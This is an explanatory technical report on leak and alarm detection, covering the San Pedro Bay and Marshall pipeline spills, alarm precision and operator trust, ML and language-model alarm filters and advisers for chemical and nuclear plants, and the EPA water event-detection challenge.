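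Beta's procedure told controllers, in bold red letters, to shut down the pipeline if the system indicated a leak, and then close valves to isolate it. The controllers instead stopped and restarted the pump. The times below are approximate.

| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | Pump restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | 17:10 | 17:40 |
| 17:52 | 17:53 | 19:03 |
| 19:15 | 19:42 | 20:29 |
| 20:39 | 20:43 | 21:12 |
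| 21:23 | 21:24 | 21:44 |
| 22:01 | 22:33 | 23:15 |
| 23:30 | 02:20 | 05:11 |
| 05:28 | 06:04 | |

The controllers had three reasons to doubt the leak alarm. They thought that the extra water was interfering with the software. The system also placed the leak at "Mile 0", on the platform, where a colleague looked and found nothing. Finally, the data link to shore kept failing, and set off six communication-loss alarms in one two-hour period that day. The day controller assumed that the link had caused the leak alarm too, telling investigators that "it happens to us all the time". The NTSB checked the records and found no correlation between the two kinds of alarm.

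Every restart brought another leak alarm within 10 to 17 minutes. These alarms alone were ambiguous, because readings at the two ends of a pipeline diverge for a few minutes after a pump starts. The night crew got better evidence by comparing the meters by hand for two hours with the pump running. They found that 16 to 20 more barrels an hour were leaving the platform than reaching the shore. They stopped the pump and sent out a boat. Its crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and reported at 05:10 that they had found no oil. A minute later the controller restarted the pump. After sunrise the same boat found a slick a mile and a half long.

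The pump ran for about seven of the 14 hours between the first alarm and the final stop. The line lost an estimated 588 barrels, or about 24,700 gallons, and the damage came to about $160 million. The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), estimated that about 34 barrels had escaped by five minutes after the first alarm. If so, a prompt shutdown and isolation could have prevented most of the spill.

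### How software infers a leak

Leak detection software usually starts from a mass balance. Oil that enters a pipeline must either come out or stay inside, so the unexplained loss over any period is

$$L = V_{\text{in}} - V_{\text{out}} - \Delta V_{\text{line}}$$

where the first two terms are the volumes measured at each end and the last is the change in the amount of oil stored in the pipe. The San Pedro system recalculated this balance at every scan of its meters, and raised an alarm when the imbalance exceeded a short-term or long-term limit. Enbridge's software had 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour alarms, with the shortest period for the largest leaks.

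Small leaks need longer periods because meters are imprecise. Suppose that random errors give each hourly balance a standard deviation σ of 10 barrels, and that the alarm sounds when the accumulated loss exceeds three standard deviations. After n hours, a leak of q barrels an hour has added nq to the imbalance, while independent errors have grown only in proportion to the square root of n. The leak typically crosses the limit when

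$$nq \geq 3\sigma\sqrt{n}, \quad \text{or} \quad n \geq \left(\frac{3\sigma}{q}\right)^2$$

A leak of 30 barrels an hour takes one hour to detect and spills 30 barrels in that time. A leak of 10 barrels an hour takes nine hours and spills 90, and a leak of 3 takes 100 hours and spills 300, so the smallest leak spills the most before the alarm sounds. A constant error in one meter is worse than random error, because averaging does not remove it.

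Beta's manual check had the same weakness. Its limits were a difference of 5% over an hour or 1.5% over a day. A loss of 20 barrels an hour would exceed the one-hour limit only if the line was carrying less than 400 barrels an hour.

Pressure gives a faster warning of a large break, but a slow leak may barely change it. The San Pedro system would stop every pump in less than five seconds if the pressure fell abnormally low. The system also estimated a leak's location from pressure readings at two gauges about 17 miles apart. According to Beta's spill plan, this estimate was accurate to within 5% of that distance for leaks above 20% of the flow. The error grew rapidly for smaller leaks, so the "Mile 0" reading was weak evidence that the pipe under the sea was intact.

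Enbridge used a more elaborate method, a hydraulic model of the whole line. The model used the pipe's dimensions and elevations and live readings of pressure, flow, temperature and density to calculate how an intact line should behave, then compared the result with the flow meters. It needed correct inputs, but when staff closed the valves at one pump station for an inspection, the pressure gauges there no longer represented the rest of the line. The analyst did not correct the model until about the end of the first restart.

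A third method, the statistical test, compares how probable the readings would be with a leak and without one. In a sequential test, the software adds up the evidence from successive readings x:

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{leak})}{p(x_i \mid \text{no leak})}$$

A volume balance raises an alarm when the total imbalance crosses a threshold. The San Pedro system combined this balance with a pattern-recognition test and showed controllers values called lambdas, which rose as a leak became more likely. The lambdas rose during the first hour after the first alarm.

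All of these methods depend on knowing how the line behaves when it isn't leaking, which is hardest to know when the flow changes. Starting a pump packs oil into the pipe before any comes out at the far end, and column separation breaks the model's assumption that liquid fills the line. Engineers can widen the alarm limits during these periods, but a leak that starts then will go undetected for longer. This is a serious drawback because the pressure changes can break a weakened pipe. Line 6B ruptured about 45 seconds after the operator raised the pressure at a downstream valve.

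A learned detector has the same difficulty if its training data come mainly from steady flow. It needs examples of start-ups, shutdowns and vapour pockets, and of leaks that begin under those conditions.

### How often control rooms find the leak

The most widely quoted figures come from Kiefner and Associates' *Leak Detection Study* (2012), which PHMSA commissioned. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *Study Finds Flaws in Pipeline Leak Detection Systems*, control rooms identified 17% of leaks from hazardous-liquid pipelines, 16% from gas transmission pipelines, and less than 1% from the local networks that deliver gas to homes and businesses. Members of the public were more likely than the companies' systems to identify a spill.

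These percentages do not measure the recall of leak detection software. Atmos International (2014), which sells such software, points out that most of the leaks occurred on pipelines with no computational system or only a very basic one. Atmos has a commercial interest in blaming old equipment, but its objection is relevant because software cannot detect leaks on lines without it. The industry associations API/AOPL (2012) also objected to a draft of the study, saying that the researchers had not examined each incident to see whether leak detection would have reduced the harm.

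Because the figures are based on who identified each leak, they also combine leaks that the software missed with leaks that it flagged but operators dismissed. At Marshall, for example, the software raised an alarm within five minutes, but an outsider identified the spill. Better software would help only with the missed leaks.

The study covered leaks from January 2010 to July 2012, and US requirements have since become stricter. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's pipelines, says all hazardous-liquid pipelines need an effective leak detection system. Older lines had until October 2024 to comply. The federal rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Leak detection*, sets a minimum list of factors companies must consider, including the speed of detection, the line's leak history and the distance to response crews. The list does not include the false-alarm rate or whether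 controllers act on the alarms.

More recent European figures cover only taps that thieves drill into pipelines. *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines* (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) reports how companies discovered eight such taps in 2024. Automatic detection found one and routine surveillance found four. In 2023, automatic detection found 22%. Cech and colleagues warn that the numbers are too small to have much statistical significance. The figures are consistent with small leaks being hard to detect automatically, since none of the 2024 taps with a known flow rate drew more than 5 cubic metres (about 31 barrels) an hour.

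### Why most leak alarms are false

The share of alarms that are true, or precision, depends on three quantities: the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate a, which is the share of leak-free readings that set off an alarm. Real leaks that raise an alarm make up b(1 − m) of all readings, and false alarms make up (1 − b)a. The precision is therefore

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)a}$$

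Suppose a detector checks a pipeline every five minutes, or 525,600 times in five years. The line leaks once in that time, and the detector catches the leak. It also raises one false alarm a month, or 60 in all. Only 1 alarm in 61 is real, even though the detector gives a false alarm on only 1 leak-free check in 8,760.

A miss rate of 20% would lower the precision only slightly, to about 1 in 76. Halving the false alarms instead would roughly double the precision, to 1 in 31.

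One leak in five years is realistic for a long pipeline. In the survey by Cech and colleagues, spills of at least one cubic metre, excluding theft, averaged 0.41 a year per 1,000 kilometres over the long term. At that rate, a line as long as Line 6B (293 miles) would spill about once every five years. The average for 2020 to 2024 was only 0.12, or about one spill in 18 years for such a line. At the same rate of one false alarm a month, about 1 alarm in 210 would be real. As spills become rarer, a larger share of leak alarms will be false unless detectors also improve.

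Enbridge's staff mistakenly applied the control room's overall experience to Line 6B, where alarms were rare. Across all of the company's lines, analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or more than 1,000 a year. The NTSB considered it natural for staff with this experience to assume column separation. But they had attributed only three alarms on Line 6B to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. If those were the only false alarms and the line leaked once in five years, about 1 alarm in 16 would be real.

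Precision also gives only the starting odds of a leak, which further evidence changes. If 1 alarm in 61 is a real leak, the odds are 1 to 60. If the controllers then find a volume difference that is 100 times as likely with a leak as without one, the odds become 100 to 60, or a probability of about 63%. A weak check changes the odds much less. If a boat searching at night would miss a real slick 80% of the time, a search that finds nothing only multiplies the odds by 0.8, too small a reduction to justify restarting the pump at San Pedro Bay.

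Repeated alarms are also weak evidence of a leak if one harmless cause could produce them all, and the controllers believed the water was such a cause. They needed a check that the water could not affect. Even without further evidence, stopping the pipeline for an alarm with a 1-in-61 chance of being real is worthwhile if a needless stop costs less than a sixtieth as much as ignoring a real leak.

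### What false alarms do to operators

Experiments confirm that people respond less to alarms that are often false. In a study that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995, students worked on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability interrupted them. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering about half if half were real. Most of the others answered nearly all or nearly none.

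Matching is a poor strategy when a person can't tell which alarms are real. An operator who answered 1 leak alarm in 61, chosen without further evidence, would ignore about 98% of real leaks, however good the detector was. The students had far more reliable alarms and faced no oil spill, so the experiment does not show that controllers would ignore so many.

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means trusting that all is well when it is silent. Unreliable alarms can harm both. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, published in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. They had 32 students track a target while monitoring a system with an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall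 performance more than an aid prone to misses, which affected only reliance. Lowering a threshold to catch more events can therefore cause false alarms that make operators less likely to trust that all is well when the alarm is silent.

That loss of reliance is not always harmful, since operators can also trust an alarm's silence too much, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. The danger is that extra checking takes attention away from other work.

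Evidence from real control rooms is less clear. A 2009 study by Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts warning US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger for themselves, while a pipeline controller cannot see the pipe and has to rely on a few instruments. False alarms may therefore do less harm where operators have a good independent view of the hazard, though the 45% false share was also far lower than 60 in 61.

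In a more recent experiment, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 92 participants, mainly chemical engineering students, handled real alarms while running a simulated formaldehyde plant. There were four groups of 23. The first had an unfiltered alarm system, and the second had one that removed less important alarms. The third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added an AI adviser. Each of the three test scenarios began with a genuine fault, so the experiment could not show how people respond after a series of false alarms.

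The method used by Amazu and colleagues could still help to detect a loss of trust. They looked for signs of a successful response in data that control systems can record routinely, such as reaction times, acknowledged alarms and the displays an operator opened. A pipeline company could use similar records to see whether controllers had begun to acknowledge leak alarms without opening the pressure and flow displays.

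False alarms may not have been the main cause in either spill. Leak alarms were rare on Line 6B, and the NTSB also blamed poor training and teamwork. Operators and analysts had not trained together, and the operators' simulator did not reproduce the software's leak alarms. At San Pedro Bay, the controllers had no formal training on the leak detection system. The night controller reported earlier false leak alarms, but the NTSB attributed the wrong response to insufficient training.

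### Taking the decision away from the operator

Enbridge's ten-minute rule required staff to shut down the line if they could not explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes, whether or not they thought the line was leaking. One operator told investigators that people had become used to exceeding the limit. False alarms encourage this, because if only 1 alarm in 61 is real, staff who break the rule will do so without a leak 60 times out of 61.

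The rule also had a gap, because controllers could keep pumping if they had an explanation for the alarm, and they could always cite column separation. A stricter rule would require evidence that a leak could not also produce. Under it, the controllers at Marshall would have had to account for the missing oil before restarting, and those at San Pedro Bay would have had to wait for a daylight search. The NTSB similarly criticized Enbridge's procedures for not ensuring that staff ruled out a leak first.

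A company that installs a learned detector also needs a rule of this kind, and a limit on false alarms that its controllers can tolerate. The training labels could also be wrong if they came from the control room's verdicts, as with the gauge faults at Buncefield. Enbridge's analysts, for example, attributed correct alarms to column separation.

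## Models that rank or hide alarms: an ammonia plant and a nuclear control room

The controllers at Marshall and San Pedro Bay had only a few alarms to judge at a time. In a large plant, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, and the operator may overlook the one that matters. Engineers call this an alarm flood, which exida describes as a rate too high for the operator to manage, such as ten or more alarms in ten minutes. Researchers have trained models to rank alarms or hide the unimportant ones, but these models help only if the critical alarms stay in view.

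### Ordinary remedies for alarm floods

Plants had ways to control alarm floods long before they considered learned models. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first issued its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the latest edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) published an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. IEC adapted it into the international standard IEC 62682, whose latest edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

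The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that nobody needs. Under ISA-18.2 an alarm requires a timely response, so Siemens' *Alarm management* (2021) advises engineers not to configure one if the operator has nothing to do. A failed pump, for example, might set off separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and a stopped motor. If the response to all three is to start the spare pump, one alarm is enough. Engineers then give each remaining alarm a priority, which under EEMUA's methods depends on how severe the consequences would be and how soon they would follow.

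IEC's rules on suppression cover shelving, repairs and cases where the control system silences an alarm automatically under conditions that engineers chose in advance. For example, a low-flow alarm means little while the pump is deliberately off. The standard also covers displays for each kind of suppressed alarm, so that staff can see what is missing from the main list. EEMUA adds an example of a hazard study in which a team reviews the plant's operating modes and the alarms planned for suppression.

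Plants measure the result against targets. A typical set in Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* allows each operator an average of fewer than 12 alarms an hour, with alarm floods less than 1% of the time. The magazine Chemical Engineering cautions that such targets need more research into how operators perform. The targets count only the alarms that reach the operator, so a filter that hid every alarm would meet them all.

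Neglecting these remedies can be dangerous. A gas well blowout killed five workers in Oklahoma in 2018. According to exida, the US Chemical Safety Board's list of contributing factors included the lack of a proper alarm review and the lack of state-based alarming, which adjusts alarms to what the plant is doing. Floods can also lead staff to silence alarms. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes a plant with so many nuisance alarms that staff had left the alarm horn disabled.

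### Predicting which alarms will return

When an operator acknowledges an alarm, the control system records that someone has seen it, but nobody yet knows whether the response will work. In *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response*, Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether the same instrument would raise another alarm within 30 minutes. Operators could then give more attention to the alarms predicted to recur.

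The fertiliser company Yara supplied 26,473 records from an ammonia plant, covering July to November 2017. Each record had 39 attributes, such as the time, the instrument and the type of event (an alarm, an acknowledgement or a return to normal). Most of the alarms came from a single episode, when a total power outage forced an emergency shutdown and there were often more than 1,000 alarms a day.

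Tamascelli and colleagues labelled an acknowledgement "YES" if another alarm from the same instrument followed within 30 minutes, and labelled all other records "NO". There were 119 "YES" records, or 0.45% of the total. They used two-thirds of the data, including 78 "YES" records, for training and the remaining 8,824 records, including 41 "YES" records, for testing.

The model was a Wide&Deep classifier, a design from recommender systems. It combines a linear part, which adds up weighted attributes, with a neural network, which can learn how attributes interact. Training adjusts both parts together, and the model gives each record a probability of being "YES". At the default threshold of 0.5, it classified 99.5% of the test records correctly but found only 2 of the 41 recurrences.

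### Why 99% accuracy can mean nothing

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{true positives} + \text{true negatives}}{\text{all records}}$$

Choosing a model by its accuracy can favour one that misses every urgent alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alarms need urgent attention. A model that never flags anything misses all 10 but is right about the other 990, so its accuracy is 99%. A second model finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 31 harmless alarms. It is right about 9 urgent alarms and 959 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 96.8%.

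The ammonia results show the same problem. The counts below follow from the published recall, precision and number of records above the lower threshold.

| Model | Recurrences found, of 41 | False flags | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 99.5% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Threshold 0.012 | 37 | 73 | 90% | 34% | 99.1% |

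At the default threshold, the trained model was right exactly as often as a model that never flags anything, because it correctly flagged two recurrences and raised two false flags. With a lower threshold, it found 35 more recurrences but was slightly less accurate. The labels inflated accuracy further, since only an acknowledgement could be labelled "YES", which made every record of a new alarm or a return to normal an easy "NO".

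Tamascelli and colleagues recognised that accuracy was misleading and treated recall as the most important measure. They defended the lower threshold because recall rose five times as much as precision fell. Those two percentages have different denominators, so counts give a clearer comparison. The lower threshold added 71 false flags, or about two for each extra recurrence found. It is worthwhile if missing a recurrence is more than twice as bad as checking a false flag.

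The 90% recall is probably optimistic. Tamascelli and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing results on the test data, and a threshold that suits one set of 41 events may suit the next set less well. Even without that problem, finding 37 of 41 is compatible with a true recall from about 77% to 96%. Many of the records also came from the same shutdown, so the result may not hold for other kinds of upset. Tamascelli and colleagues called for tests on live data.

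A miss does less harm in this design than in a filter. The original alarm has already sounded and an operator has acknowledged it, so the operator loses only an extra warning. But an operator who comes to rely on the flags may treat an unflagged alarm as solved. That belief could be wrong even when the 30-minute label supports it, for example if the upset spreads to a different instrument or returns after 40 minutes.

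Tamascelli (2024), in *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Dynamic Risk Management in the Chemical Industry*, later tried to identify the cause of a whole flood. He treated each fault type as an author and the alarms as its words. For each fault type, a set of language-processing models learned which alarms tend to appear near each other. A scoring system then compared a new flood with each fault type's usual pattern. On simulated data, accuracy exceeded 77% for four of the six fault types but was lower for the other two. A flood with a seventh cause would be harder to identify, since the most similar of the six could still be wrong.

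### Learning which alarms to expect in a reactor

In an older nuclear control room, an emergency shutdown of the reactor, called a trip, might set off 20 to 30 alarms on several panels. A new digital control room can show 150 to 200 on one screen. Many of them are normal consequences of the trip. A state-based system can hide these expected alarms, but an operator or instructor first has to run each scenario and list its expected alarms by hand.

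*Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Langstrand, Nguyen and McDonald, 2019) describes an attempt at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology to learn the expected alarms from data. Idaho National Laboratory commissioned the work. The researchers used a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor with 655 process signals, such as pressures and temperatures, and 751 possible alarms. In the first year they recorded 11 runs. Three covered normal operation at full power, and the rest included a reactor trip, in some cases followed by equipment faults.

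The researchers ended that year with a live test in which coolant began to leak two minutes after a trip. An experienced operator checked the output. The models filtered some alarms correctly, filtered others wrongly, and left some on the list that they should have removed. The researchers adjusted the models afterwards but had no time to repeat the test.

The following year, Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020), in *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant*, recorded 20 more varied runs. They trained a neural network suited to sequences to read ten seconds of process signals and predict the state of every alarm, with 0 for off and 1 for on. The software then subtracts the prediction from the actual state:

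$$d_i = a_i - p_i$$

Here a is the actual state of alarm i and p is the predicted one. An alarm counts as unexpected if d exceeds a threshold, which Langstrand and colleagues set at 0.8. For an active alarm, a is 1, so it counts as unexpected only if p is below 0.2. An active alarm with a p of just 0.25 would count as expected, and a filter would hide it.

One test scenario was a planned shutdown from 8% power. Active alarms increased from 11 to 40, all of them normal for that procedure, but the model wrongly marked six as unexpected. When the researchers added a failed steam-flow signal and a feedwater pump trip, it correctly marked all three resulting alarms as unexpected. They then simulated a broken steam line, which brought the total to 89 alarms. The model marked 46 of the new alarms as unexpected but marked one as expected because that alarm had appeared earlier in the shutdown.

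The other scenario began at full power. For training, the researchers triggered a trip and an emergency injection of cooling water with no underlying fault, so that the model would learn the 105 alarms these actions normally produce. In the test, a leaking coolant pipe caused the trip and the injection. The model marked 36 of 105 alarms as unexpected, including early ones that pointed to the loss of coolant. It had done less well in initial tests, recognising only 42 of 80 expected alarms in one run.

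Cutting 105 alarms to 36 would make a list much easier to read, but Langstrand and colleagues did not report how many of the other 69 an operator would have wanted to see. Two former operators of the plant the simulator was modelled on reviewed the work but, when asked directly, would not say whether the model had suppressed and let through the right alarms.

They also questioned how much a shorter list would help. After the steam line break, 89 alarms remained on the display, too many for an operator to find the cause quickly. They wanted the model to separate alarms that reveal a cause, such as high pressure in the containment building, from abnormal ones that merely follow from it. In the coolant leak, the operator would probably have been watching pressure and water level, and would have tripped the reactor by hand before the automatic system did.

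### How a wrong plant state hides a real alarm

The same alarm can be normal in one plant state and a sign of danger in another. During the planned shutdown in the tests, operators deliberately lowered the coolant pressure to 1,900 pounds per square inch. Suppose the procedure normally sets off a low-pressure alarm, and the model has been trained to predict it. A pipe leak may also lower the pressure and set off the same alarm. The predictions below are invented, but the threshold of 0.8 is the one Langstrand and colleagues used.

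| What is happening | What the model recognises | Predicted alarm state | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned pressure reduction | Planned reduction | 0.90 | 0.10 | Hidden correctly |
| Leak | Abnormal pressure loss | 0.05 | 0.95 | Shown |
| Leak | Planned reduction | 0.90 | 0.10 | Real alarm hidden |

In the last row, the sensor has measured the pressure correctly and the conventional alarm has tripped. The old system would have shown the alarm, because a fixed limit does not depend on why the pressure is falling. The filter hides it because ten seconds of readings from a slow leak can look like those from a planned pressure reduction.

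A plant state can also be wrong for simpler reasons. The test software lets a user choose which trained model to load, so an operator could leave the shutdown model running after the plant returned to power. A frozen sensor could make an old state appear to continue.

Langstrand and colleagues did not test whether the subtraction could also reveal alarms that fail to come on, for example because a gauge is stuck. If the model predicts that an alarm should be on and it is off, the difference is close to −1, and a system could warn operators when it finds large negative differences. This would work only if other signals gave the model enough information to predict the missing alarm.

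Whether a filter reduces risk overall depends on how often it hides a critical alarm and how much it improves the response to the others. If operators and equipment respond correctly to a share r of the critical alarms on display, and the filter hides a share h, the alarm layer works with probability

$$r \times (1 - h)$$

Suppose h is 5%. In quiet conditions, operators might respond correctly to 90% of the alarms they see, with or without the filter. The filter would then lower the overall success rate to 85.5% and raise the probability of failure from 0.10 to 0.145, which is too high for the usual tenfold risk reduction. In an alarm flood, the success rate might be 40% without the filter and 80% for the alarms it still displays. The filter would then raise the overall success rate to 76%.

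These invented figures suggest that a plant should turn on a filter only during alarm floods. The first few alarms would then stay on display, and they are often the most informative. In the coolant leak test, for example, the first alarm came from a radiation monitor.

### Safeguards for a filter

The most effective safeguard is to exempt safety alarms from the filter. Many sites already keep a list of these alarms. EEMUA has a class of "highly managed alarms", which includes alarms that serve as protection layers, and IEC covers a separate display for safety-related alarms. If these alarms go directly to their own display and horn, an error in identifying the plant state cannot hide them. The exempt list has to stay short, or the exempt alarms could themselves cause an alarm flood.

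An exemption protects only the alarms that engineers have already identified as critical. An ordinary alarm can become important in an unusual accident, so operators also need access to the full list. The former nuclear operators recommended sending the plant's data along two separate paths, one to the normal display, which would keep showing everything, and one to the model and its own monitor. Langstrand and colleagues similarly showed the original list beside the filtered one in their tests.

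Operators may not read the full alarm list even when it is available. At Buncefield, the window for Tank 912 was open but hidden behind others on the only screen. A permanent second monitor avoids that problem, but an operator may still look only at the shorter list during an alarm flood. A plant that wants to count an alarm as a safeguard should therefore assume that operators will not see it if the filter hides it, unless tests with real crews show otherwise.

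The system should also log every alarm it hides, with the time, the model version and the predicted state. Engineers can review the log after each upset and count the critical alarms that operators did not see, a figure missing from the nuclear tests. They can also include the filter in the replays used to check learned detectors, and extend EEMUA's hazard study to cover what would happen if the model recognised the wrong state. If the model stops or receives stale data, the display should automatically return to the full alarm list.

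If the model ranks alarms instead of hiding them, the log should record how long each critical alarm took to reach the part of the list that operators could see.

### Language models as alarm advisers

A language model could read the alarm list together with sensor readings and procedures, then suggest a cause and a response in plain words. *From Detection to Action* (2026) argues for such systems because alarm floods overwhelm operators and expertise differs between shifts. Language models also don't need a large set of examples for each task, which matters for rare accidents. The ammonia model had only 78 positive cases to learn from.

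*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an early test that connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to an experimental rig for small modular reactors. The model read 31 measurements at once. When the rig produced no power even though the instruments showed voltage and current, the model correctly attributed this to fully inserted control rods and not to broken equipment. It suggested withdrawing the rods in steps of 5%, with a 30-second pause after each. This shows that a language model can combine readings into a useful explanation, but a few good answers do not establish how often it would be wrong in an emergency.

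In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) ran a harder test on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant. A language model responded to each new alarm and checked the plant every two hours. It could change control settings, switch on existing control functions, start approved procedures or do nothing, but it could not move valves directly. Software simulated the next six hours before accepting a change to the settings or control functions. Alhazmi ran each version of the system through 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time.

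The models stabilised almost every disturbance that would have shut down a plant with its more advanced controls switched off. They also found causes that a fixed table of rules missed. But conventional advanced control could handle the same shutdown scenarios, so the results do not show that a plant with those controls needs a language model to avoid shutting down. The simulation used for predictions also had exact information about the plant's state and the disturbance affecting it, which no real control room would have.

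Even with that advantage, the models sometimes intervened in upsets that would have corrected themselves, abandoned correct diagnoses and, when set to reason less, misdiagnosed faults. Their performance also depended on which calculated quantities the summary of the plant's condition included. The summary had a length limit, and during an alarm flood the software gave priority to active alarms and safety margins. The summary therefore also filters information, and the model may not detect a hazard that the summary omits.

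A model that reads only alarms has a more basic limit, because the equipment at fault may not have raised one. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) tested methods for finding the source of simulated alarm storms in telecom networks. When a site lost power, its equipment raised no alarms, and the only alarms came from other devices that were still working. A language model given the alarm list scored at or near zero, even when it could make ten queries about the network. Only a method that followed the connections between devices found the site that had lost power. In a plant, an adviser would likewise need data on how equipment connects and would have to check for instruments that have stopped reporting.

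In the other telecom tests, the language model did worse than using each alarm's severity label. That comparison favoured the label, because the simulator always marked the alarm from the true cause as critical. Real labels are less reliable. Still, managers of a plant with carefully set alarm priorities should check whether a language model improves on those priorities before paying for one.

Operators also need to know when to doubt the advice, and a model's own estimate of its confidence may not help. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes an adviser for faults in cloud computing systems, found that the model's stated confidence was unreliable and changed between runs of the same scenario. The adviser instead uses a label that software calculates from the steps of the investigation. A plant could similarly show operators which readings support a diagnosis and which checks nobody has made yet.

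Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden nuclear research project, warns that operators may trust an AI adviser when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Bye also argues that 94% correct answers might satisfy an AI engineer but would fall far short of the standard for nuclear process control, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a million. The comparison is fair if the plant's safety depends on the answer. Bye instead proposes using the language model to supplement the operators' own analysis and basing the safety claim on traditional systems.

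Even an adviser with no direct control can cause harm by recommending a bad action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes judging the action separately from the diagnosis. A model might correctly identify a loss of cooling but recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow meter or that the operator has no authority to take. The framework rejects a recommendation that fails any of its safety checks, however good the diagnosis. It currently covers a simulated reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues state that a pass does not certify a system as safe.

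The framework also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor. At San Pedro Bay, an adviser unsure about the leak could still have given good advice by recommending that the controllers keep the pump off until daylight. But some upsets get worse while the operator gathers evidence, so the plant profiles can set limits on delay that the adviser cannot change.

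Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. This could show whether crews in a training simulator check the advice they get, but in a live control room it would add another false signal during an alarm flood, when operators have the least time to check it.

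## Detecting contamination and attacks in water systems: how scoring can hide missed events

A miss is easy to count when each test case is a single tank transfer. But contamination or a cyberattack can last for thousands of readings, and a detector may flag only some of them. Researchers score such detectors in several ways, and under one popular method, a detector that flags readings at random can get a nearly perfect score. Two examples show how much the scoring method matters: a US government test of products for water utilities, and tests of many machine-learning detectors on data from a small treatment plant in Singapore.

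### The EPA challenge

Water utilities measure chlorine, acidity, conductivity and other properties of the water in their pipes, often every minute or two. Nobody can watch all these readings, so some utilities use event detection systems, programs that raise an alert when the water looks abnormal. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began testing these programs, which had never had a thorough independent evaluation. According to EPA's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013), 16 teams registered. Eight soon withdrew, and three more left after seeing how poorly their programs did at one station. The remaining five submitted CANARY (from Sandia National Laboratories and EPA itself), OptiEDS, ana::tool, BlueBox and Event Monitor.

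Four utilities supplied a year of records from six monitoring stations. The developers trained their systems on the first three months, and EPA kept the rest for the test. EPA found only 13 periods of abnormal water, so it added simulated contamination. It changed the recorded sensor values using earlier measurements of each contaminant's effect, which kept the real noise, pump changes and sensor faults in the background. In EPA's worked example, each milligram of contaminant per litre lowers the chlorine reading by 0.3 milligrams per litre. Six contaminants, two peak concentrations, two patterns over time and four start times gave 96 events at each station, or 576 in all.

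| System | Stations | Simulated events detected | False alarms per station per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 6 | 406 of 576 (70%) | 0.92 |
| OptiEDS | 6 | 405 of 576 (70%) | 1.19 |
| ana::tool | 4 | 178 of 384 (46%) | 0.12 |
| BlueBox | 3 | 236 of 288 (82%) | 0.35 |
| Event Monitor | 3 | 224 of 288 (78%) | 2.41 |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, even the versions tested. The systems covered different stations, and their developers made different choices about how many false alarms to accept. The stations also differed greatly, and one with erratic water quality and frequent sensor faults produced 3,746 of the 5,687 false alarms. EPA had deliberately chosen difficult sites, and the developers could not adjust their settings after seeing the first results, although they would do so at a real utility.

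EPA also varied the thresholds to see how many false alarms came with each gain in detection. At one station, ana::tool could detect 42% of events with 0.97 false alarms a week. A lower threshold raised detection to 53% with 1.1 false alarms a week, or about one more every eight weeks. The next step raised detection to only 58% and added a false alarm about every two weeks. EPA suggested stopping near the point where the gains start to shrink. This rule of thumb is reasonable, but it ignores how much harm a missed contamination event would do.

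The systems missed weak contamination most often. For example, ana::tool detected 74% of the events with high concentrations but only 18% of those with low ones. The two contaminants that left the measured organic carbon unchanged were the hardest to detect. Detection also depended on when an event began. At one station, ana::tool detected every event that began at a certain time and CANARY detected none. With the same settings but a different start time, CANARY detected 96% and ana::tool 13%. Two detectors trained on the same records can therefore miss different events, although a utility that ran both would also get the false alarms of both.

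The five systems detected 69% of the simulated events but only 31% of the real ones (16 of 51), counting each system's attempt at each event separately. The real events were generally shorter, and there were only 13 of them, which EPA considered too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with detection rates based only on simulated events.

Some of the detections also came late. The systems took an average of 5.5 readings to detect contamination that rose sharply and 22 readings when it rose gradually. At a station that reports every two minutes, 22 readings take about 45 minutes, but at one that reports every 20 minutes they take more than seven hours. These averages leave out the missed events, so a system can appear faster because it misses events it would otherwise have detected late.

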